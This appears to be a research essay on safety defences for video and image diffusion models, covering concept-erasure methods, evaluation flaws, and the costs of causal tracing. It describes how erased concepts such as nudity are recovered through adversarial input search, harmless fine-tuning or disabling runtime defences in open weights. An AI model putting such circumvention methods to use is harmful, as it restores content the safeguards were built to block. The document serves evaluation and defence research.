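Their defence, MUTE, compares two predictions at each denoising step, one with the full prompt and one in which an average vector replaces the verb:

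new prediction = prediction − α × mask × (prediction − prediction without the verb)

The mask is high where the two predictions differ most, and α is normally 5. In a test on five violent movements, MUTE lowered a score for the presence of the movement by 1.84, while a random direction of the same size lowered it by 1.19. Nearly two thirds of the apparent effect can thus come from a disturbance unrelated to the movement. The remaining third, which could not be isolated without the random control, is evidence that the chosen direction carries specific information.

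### Measuring the event

The score in that test also has a problem, because it comes from X-CLIP, a model that measures how well a video matches a description but hardly responds to the order of frames. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the frames of 168 clips of real actions, X-CLIP's average similarity went from 0.2429 to 0.2430. The score therefore probably reflects the people, objects and poses in a clip more than the kick itself. Human judgements do support MUTE as a defence. In comparisons with VideoEraser, seventeen volunteers preferred MUTE's suppression of the movement 57.9% of the time and VideoEraser's 12.1% of the time. But they did not see videos made with the random direction.

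The neglect of frame order goes back to some of the earliest work in this area. In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (2024), Pang, Xiong and colleagues had 403 people label generated videos and obtained 937 unsafe ones. To define the categories, the researchers first averaged the CLIP vectors of each video's frames and grouped similar averages. The resulting categories were distorted, terrifying, pornographic, violent and political content. The average does not depend on the order of the frames, so this grouping could not have separated a harmful sequence from a harmless one with the same frames. T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark from the same year, has 14 categories, three of which concern time.

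Averages also hide brief harm. If four frames out of 81 are harmful, the average rate is only 5%. Liao and colleagues therefore also count a video as a failure if any sampled frame shows the erased concept. By this stricter measure, their defence still failed in 13% of videos for artistic styles and 17% for objects in CogVideoX-5B. The rule is sensible for nudity but does not help with a shove, because the harm may not be visible in any single frame.

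A model that watches the frames in order is a better judge, though not yet a reliable one. Cao and colleagues' judge agreed fairly well with people about clips in the right order. For shuffled clips, it still rated 54% as harmful, whereas a majority of people did so for only 11%. A trace could record a second quantity to separate the two kinds of harm:

order effect = harm score of the clip − harm score of the same frames shuffled

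With this judge, the order effect would come out too small, so a low value should not count as proof that order is irrelevant.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* combines several frame detectors with a video-language model to label each short segment of a clip. Fifty people checked 790 segments. They agreed that 96.1% of the flagged segments were harmful, and the flags covered 82.8% of all harmful segments. The combination was least reliable for harmful sequences of actions, where a trace would need it most. A separate safety model flagged 22.0% of segments, while the combination flagged 38.1%. A trace therefore seems to need at least two unrelated judges and a human check of a sample. Segment labels would also help with tracing by showing when the harm begins.

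A patch can also appear to work by chance. In Cao and colleagues' tests, changing the random start changed the verdict for 32% of prompts. Suppose each patch has a 5% chance of flipping the verdict by luck. If 42 blocks are each tested once, independently, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95⁴², or 88%. The researcher must therefore choose blocks using one set of prompts and random starts and test them on another.

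### What the runs would cost

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, list high running costs and inadequate content safeguards as separate problems for video generators. In causal tracing they are connected, because every patch requires a new video:

total time = blocks × prompt pairs × time segments × windows of denoising steps × time per video

*Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) gives 73 seconds per video for Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion weights, which has 30 blocks, and 217 seconds for CogVideoX-5B, which has 42. The table shows the time on one machine for 100 prompt pairs, patching in one direction with one random start.

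| What the researcher patches | Wan 2.1 (1.3B) | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Each block, over the whole clip and all steps | 2.5 days | 10.6 days |
| Each block in 8 separate time segments | 20 days | 84 days |
| The same, in 10 separate windows of steps | 203 days | 844 days |

Timings depend heavily on hardware and clip length. *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (2026) reports 181 seconds for a CogVideoX video, while Xu and colleagues measured 7.95 seconds per frame on an Nvidia A6000, or about 390 seconds for 49 frames. If a shorter clip took only 116 seconds, the three figures for CogVideoX-5B would still be 5.6, 45 and 450 days. Patching in both directions doubles these times, and using four random starts quadruples them again. The runs are independent, so many machines can share the work.

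Larger models are much slower. Wan 2.1, with 14 billion weights and a higher resolution, takes 67 seconds per denoising step, so a 50-step video takes 56 minutes. A step for one frame takes 1.3 seconds, but one frame cannot show an event.

Storage is a problem too. One block's output in the small Wan model is 32,760 tokens with 1,536 values each, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per value. Saving the outputs of 30 blocks over 50 steps, with and without the prompt, takes roughly 300 gigabytes per clip. Running the source video alongside the patched ones and copying states as they arise would avoid this storage but add computing time.

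Researchers can save time without losing accuracy by starting each patched run from a saved latent. If a patch begins at step 20, the first 19 steps are the same as in the unpatched run and don't need to be repeated. With ten equal windows, the average run then needs 27.5 steps instead of 50, which cuts the 844 days to 464.

Other shortcuts give something up:

- **Estimating effects from gradients.** This covers all states together, but the estimates need exact checks. Li and colleagues also estimated effects on the predicted velocity at single steps, which is not the same as whether an event occurs in the finished video.
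- **Patching only early steps.** In Li and colleagues' example, the ball's path was settled after about five of 50 steps. A trace limited to those steps would run ten times fewer tests than one that covered all ten windows, but it would miss anything that forms later, such as blood on a shirt.
- **Testing groups of blocks first.** Six groups of seven blocks need a seventh as many runs as 42 single blocks. Two blocks with opposite effects could cancel out inside a group, and the researcher would then drop both.
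- **Stopping before the video is finished.** Pang and colleagues trained classifiers on intermediate denoising results and saved up to 90% of the computation with about 92% accuracy. Patched runs may look unlike anything such a classifier has seen, and nobody would see how the event turned out.
- **Using a faster generator.** Self-Forcing, a four-step model trained to imitate the small Wan 2.1, makes an 81-frame clip in 13.1 seconds. Testing its 30 blocks on 100 pairs would take 11 hours. The results would describe the fast model, which may have reorganised what it learned from the slow one.

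### An experiment on how an event ends

The fast model is probably the best place to start, because it also solves the minimal-pair problem. Self-Forcing generates a clip in seven segments, and each segment can draw only on itself and earlier ones. The prompt can change partway through. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* tested such changes in 360 clips. Harmful content followed in 33.8% of the clips whose prompt switched to an unsafe request and in 5.0% of those whose prompt switched to another harmless one.

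Both runs in a pair would begin with the same noise and the prompt "two men argue in a car park". After the third segment, the prompt would change to "the taller man shoves the other man" in one run and "the taller man hugs the other man" in the other. The first three segments would be identical. Both endings involve a step forward and physical contact, which removes much of the difference in movement. At the success rate above, about 300 such pairs, each showing a different scene, would yield 100 in which the harmful ending appears.

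The researcher would then patch the fourth segment, where the endings separate, at each of the 30 blocks and four denoising steps. Copying the whole segment keeps its time positions consistent. Each run keeps its own prompt, and the prompt for the later segments could bring back the original ending, so a second version should patch the same block in all four remaining segments.

Both a block's full output and its update (the part the block itself adds) are worth patching. Patching the output shows how early the ending can be transferred, and patching the update shows which blocks contribute to the ending.

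The fourth segment alone would take 48,000 runs (120 places × 2 kinds of patch × 2 directions × 100 pairs). Each run can start from the shared opening and takes about 7.5 seconds, so one machine would need just over four days, or 17 days with four random starts.

The controls matter as much as the patches. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, patches in both directions and tests whether a plausible state from another prompt, or any different state at all, has the same effect. For video, the controls could be:

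| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Copy a run's own states back into it | Whether the code works, since nothing should change |
| Copy the same block from an unrelated harmless scene | Whether any foreign state removes the shove |
| Add a random change of the same size | Whether disturbance alone explains the effect |
| Copy the same block from a shove in another scene | Whether the state carries shoving in general or only these men's positions |
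| Copy between a hug and a handshake | Whether the block controls actions in general |

Two judges would watch the last four segments in order and estimate the probability that one man shoves the other. People would check a sample. The judges would also record whether the men and the car park still look the same.

The researcher would use half of the pairs to find the blocks and the other half to test them, with the criteria fixed beforehand. A cause could reasonably be called localised if replacing the updates of at most three neighbouring blocks closed half of the gap between the endings in both directions, while unrelated states and random changes closed less than a tenth. If the shove disappeared only after the researcher had replaced the updates of most of the 30 blocks, that would be evidence against a localised cause.

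Two other outcomes are quite likely. The same blocks might also turn a hug into a handshake, which would mean they determine what the men do next and have no special connection with harm. Alternatively, copying the harmful states into the harmless run might produce a shove, but copying the harmless states into the harmful run might not prevent one. The model would then have more than one way to produce the shove, and a defence aimed at these blocks would probably fail.

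A positive result would still apply only to the fast model. Checking the same three blocks together in the original Wan 2.1, with prompts that describe the whole scene, would require 200 patched videos for the two directions and take about four hours.

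## Whether a neutralised concept is gone or only avoided

When a generator no longer depicts a shove, it may have lost the ability to do so, or the intervention may only be steering it away from doing so. The difference becomes important once somebody removes the steering, trains the model further, or gives it an input the developers never tried.

The output of an ordinary prompt cannot show whether a concept is gone or only avoided. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even when the prompt is a string of random letters. So if a model responds to "a dog" with a coherent picture of something else, it may have lost the concept of a dog, or it may only have stopped connecting the word with the concept. The paper calls the first case destruction and the second avoidance. A model is unlikely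 to produce a destroyed concept by any method, but it could still produce an avoided one by some means other than the usual prompt.

### Seven erasure methods

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. To test whether each concept was gone or only avoided, they tried to bring it back by searching for other inputs, supplying part of a picture, or adding noise during generation. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in two of these tests, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model should have kept.

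| Method | Concept named in the prompt | After a search for other inputs | From a picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD, whole U-Net | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
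| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with an ordinary prompt, but they differ on the other tests. The concept was easiest to recover after the first three methods in the table, which change only the cross-attention layers. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to be less likely to produce pictures of the concept, came closest to destroying the concept. But the methods that made the concept hardest to recover also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

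Both recovery tests can overstate how much of a concept survived. In the fourth column, the original model completed the first 10 of the 50 denoising steps, so part of the concept may have been in the picture before the erased model took over. An input fitted to example pictures can also add information, so a successful search doesn't prove that the concept had survived intact. The low figure for gradient ascent suggests that a fitted input cannot supply everything, although that model was also worse at drawing in general.

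### The same question in video

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) ran a similar search on three video generators, keeping all the weights fixed. It tested three defences, including SAFREE, which works at runtime, and T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the model. The table shows how often a detector found nudity before and after the search.

| Generator | No defence | SAFREE, before → after | T2VUnlearning, before → after |
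|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1% | 35.2% → 56.2% | 19.6% → 28.9% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1% | 38.5% → 58.3% | 11.1% → 12.4% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3% | 45.8% → 51.7% | 18.6% → 31.3% |

The paper concludes that none of the defences fully removes the concept. This was certain in advance for SAFREE, which leaves the weights unchanged. The T2VUnlearning results are more informative. The search clearly recovered something in Wan2.2-5B, but the rise of 1.3 percentage points in CogVideoX-5B is too small to mean much, since changing the number of example videos in the search moved the CogVideoX-2B result by up to five points.

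With SAFREE, CogVideoX-5B produced slightly more nudity after the search than it had on ordinary prompts with no defence. The search can evidently find inputs that elicit more nudity than ordinary prompts do, so the fair comparison would be with the original model after the same search.

Xie and colleagues also report that erased concepts can "progressively resurface" during a clip, which checks that sample only a few early frames could miss. For nudity, however, the effect looks small. With one defence on CogVideoX-2B, the average detection score was 0.26 and its variance across frames was about 0.0001. If the score rose steadily, that variance would correspond to an increase of roughly 0.03 from the first frame to the last.

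### Concepts that return after harmless training

People who download a generator often fine-tune it, for example to draw their own dog or to imitate a house style. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects an earlier erasure. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each model on other material from the same domain. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. The table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after fine-tuning for five of the methods.

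| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Three of these methods lost most of their effect even though nobody was trying to undo them. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) studied ESD and UCE and likewise found that light fine-tuning could bring erased concepts back with high visual fidelity.

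UCE hardly changed in Suriyakumar and colleagues' test, but it was the easiest method to get around in Lu and colleagues' test. So a model can retain nearly everything about a concept and still keep avoiding it after further training. The researchers attribute this to UCE redirecting a name straight to something more general, such as "a person", which is hard to disturb by accident. Unsafe content has no single name to redirect, which may be why UCE left almost two thirds of it in place from the start.

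They also analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model to explain the return. Fine-tuning pushes the weights along certain directions, and some of these may overlap with the directions that the erasure had cleared. Using the same *a* as in the mixing rule for noise, the result is:

push into the erased directions ≥ 2 × √(1 − a) × √overlap

If *a* is 0.36 and the overlap is 0.04, the push is at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so a small overlap can have a large effect. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some return of the concept inevitable. The formula does not quite support this, because it defines the overlap by the fine-tuning direction least aligned with the concept. If even one direction has no alignment with the concept, the overlap is zero and the formula does not guarantee any push.

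Pictures of other celebrities are fairly similar to the erased ones. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner test in *Erased but Recoverable*. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned it on four photographs of a dog. With ESD, the basic failure rate rose from 2% to 24%. The failure rate on one set of adversarial prompts rose from 20% to 51%, but on another it fell from 47% to 24%, so harmless training does not weaken an erasure in every respect.

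Their remedy is to freeze the 30 most stable attention heads, those that ordinary fine-tuning changes least, and let the erasure alter the rest. After training on the dog, the failure rate was 6% with this method and 34% with the same erasure and no frozen heads. But freezing 30 random heads and freezing the 30 least stable ones each gave 4%. The stable heads did better on one set of adversarial prompts, mostly because the erasure was stronger there to begin with. Freezing some heads clearly helped, but the benefit of choosing them by stability is much less certain. All these rates are multiples of two percentage points, so each probably rests on about 50 pictures.

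Li and colleagues say that no change to the weights, including their own method, is guaranteed to withstand deliberate retraining on the erased concept. Orgad and colleagues' pruned language models had the same weakness.

### Hosted and downloadable models

The importance of removing a concept, rather than only avoiding it, depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts a generator controls every run. Zhang and colleagues designed their attention defence for this setting, where an attacker can send prompts and see the pictures but cannot change the weights or switch off the defence. Avoiding the concept is enough here if the defence works for every kind of input the service accepts. The company can also add filters and replace the intervention when someone finds a gap. Hosting is less secure if customers can upload adapters or fine-tune the model, because they then control part of what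 runs.

A user who downloads a model's weights can turn off a runtime defence such as steering or CLEAR, which ends any avoidance that depends on it. This is a practical concern for video because open-weight generators such as CogVideoX and Wan are widely deployed, according to *FADE* (2026).

An edit to the weights may last if it goes deep enough, but a deep edit may also damage harmless content, and later fine-tuning may still undo it. Even if an edit lasts, anyone who wants an unedited version of Stable Diffusion or Wan can get one, because the original weights are already public. An edited copy of such a model mainly helps people who want the protection, such as a school that wants to avoid generating violent pictures by accident. To restrict people who don't want the protection, a developer has to edit the model before its first release.

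Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible if a user unknowingly brings back content that the developer had removed. The developer cannot control what happens after release, and the user may have no reason to suspect that fine-tuning on photographs of a dog could restore the content. A developer who advertises that a concept has been erased from a model should at least say whether the erasure survives ordinary fine-tuning.

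### How an evaluation can mislead

Most methods for finding a harmful direction need a classifier to label examples. If researchers then use the same classifier to test the result, its errors affect both steps. For example, a detector that misses nudity in oil paintings will supply no examples of it for building the defence, and will miss it again in the test. Kundu and colleagues reduced this risk by checking part of their results with a second classifier.

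The problem can also arise in training. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, use a classifier to decide which examples should influence the erasure most:

weight of an example = classifier's confidence that the concept is present ÷ average confidence

This concentrates training on cases where the concept still appears, and it reduced the return of nudity from new random starts by 67% on average. But examples that the classifier misses get almost no weight, so checking for them requires a different judge.

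The paper also documents an error in how researchers sample. Many benchmarks use one fixed random start for each prompt. In a test of 4,000 pictures from models that had supposedly unlearned a concept, nearly 1,000 still showed it. Even for prompts that gave a safe picture with the benchmark's own start, changing only the random start brought the concept back in up to 55% of pictures. Ordinary users get a new random start each time, so the concept can return without an attack.

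Nudity is the most common test of safety because detectors for it are easy to obtain, but it is a poor proxy for other harms. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that UCE left 2.3% of objects but 64.9% of unsafe content, a category that covered self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. Lu and colleagues left abstract ideas such as violence out of their study. A detector of exposed body parts also cannot identify child abuse images, because it does not tell an adult from a child, and researchers cannot create such images to test whether a model still produces them. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) instead assesses whether a model has been specialised for this material without generating any.

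A ruined picture usually passes a safety test. Suriyakumar and colleagues remark that a model producing nothing but noise would score perfectly, and they excluded one method from their test of unsafe content because it had left the model unable to generate any images. Kundu and colleagues' collapsed videos passed in the same way. The remedy is to sort every output into three groups, as in this invented example with 100 prompts:

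| | Harmful | Safe and usable | Ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| Defence A | 10 | 84 | 6 |
| Defence B | 2 | 30 | 68 |

By the usual safety rate, defence B wins with 98% against 90%. It is plainly the worse product.

Damage to neighbouring content is harder to see, because a general quality score averages over thousands of captions unrelated to the erased concept. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also affect Edvard Munch, but have no firm answer. For violence, the neighbours would include boxing, surgery, stage fights and news footage. A developer has to decide which of these the model should keep before measuring whether it has.

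An erasure can fail even when its training loss is low. When Liu and Zhang applied ESD to six violent movements in Wan 2.1, the loss fell by about 97%, but three of the six movements became no weaker, and punching and slapping scored higher than before. Liu and Zhang suggest that classifier-free guidance amplifies whatever remains of the concept. If an edit removes 80% of a concept's contribution and the guidance weight is 5, guidance multiplies the remaining 0.2 by 5, giving 1.0, the concept's original strength before guidance.

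Automatic scores can also disagree with human ratings. When Xie and colleagues tested objects erased from CogVideoX-2B with T2VUnlearning, their classifier recognised more of the objects after the search (10.3%, up from 7.4%), but human ratings of how recognisable they were fell from 0.70 to 0.52. Whether the search appears to have recovered the objects therefore depends on which measure is used.

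### A minimum for a convincing evaluation

A claim that a model no longer produces some kind of harm should come with at least the following:

1. Results for each kind of harm separately, on the same prompts with and without the defence, using many random starts and stating the number of tests. If no failure occurs in *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. A clean result in 300 tests is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, or 10,000 harmful videos in a million.
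2. Two judges that played no part in building the defence, and people who check a random sample without knowing which outputs come from the defended model.
3. The number of ruined outputs, and results for a list of harmless neighbours that the researchers chose beforehand.
4. A control in which a random change of the same size, or the same change at a random location, replaces the defence.
5. Adversarial prompts, including some written by a person who knows how the defence works.
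6. For downloadable weights, the failure rate after several kinds of harmless fine-tuning and after deliberate retraining. The original model should undergo the same tests, to show what the training would have done without any erasure.

The sixth item is unnecessary for a hosted model that nobody outside the company can train. Testing every way content can enter such a model, including reference pictures and starting frames, is more useful. A developer who reports only the first five items can claim that the model avoids a concept in the tested conditions. The developer also needs the sixth to claim that the concept is gone, and even then the evidence covers only the attempts that somebody made.

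### Publishing what holds a safeguard in place

Research that identifies the neurons on which refusal depends can help developers protect them, but it can help attackers disable them too. An edited model may also leak information, even if its provider doesn't explain the edit. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, found that the weights can reveal which concepts a provider has erased. If a provider removed certain people from a model to protect their privacy, the edit could expose who they were.

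Lu and colleagues warn that erasure methods could also be used to suppress culturally or politically significant concepts. A government that wanted to stop a generator from depicting a particular protest would need much the same technique as a company that wanted to prevent gore.

The case for publishing these failures is strong. People who fine-tune models need to know that an erasure may not last, and a company that advertises the erasure is unlikely to tell them. Published failures have also led directly to better methods, including those of Li and colleagues and of Komaei Koma and colleagues. Secrecy offers little protection for models with public weights, since anyone can study them. Outsiders also need to know what a defence changes before they can check a claim that it is safe.

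The main reason for caution is that nobody can recall a released model. A company can repair a hosted service within days, but a weakness in downloaded weights stays usable for as long as people keep copies. A defender also has to block every route to the harmful content, because an attacker needs only one, and a ready-made tool gives that route to people who could not have found it themselves.

Publishing failure rates, controls and measurements of damage is useful to almost everyone and gives an attacker little help. Publishing exact locations, working inputs and altered weights helps an attacker much more. If a company hosts the model, it makes sense to tell the company first and publish after the repair. When the weights are already public, delaying publication achieves less because no repair will reach the existing copies, so the decision depends more on how severe the harm is. Lu and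 colleagues endangered nobody by releasing their code for restoring concepts such as churches and golf balls, but it would be indefensible to release similar code for restoring a model's ability to depict child abuse.
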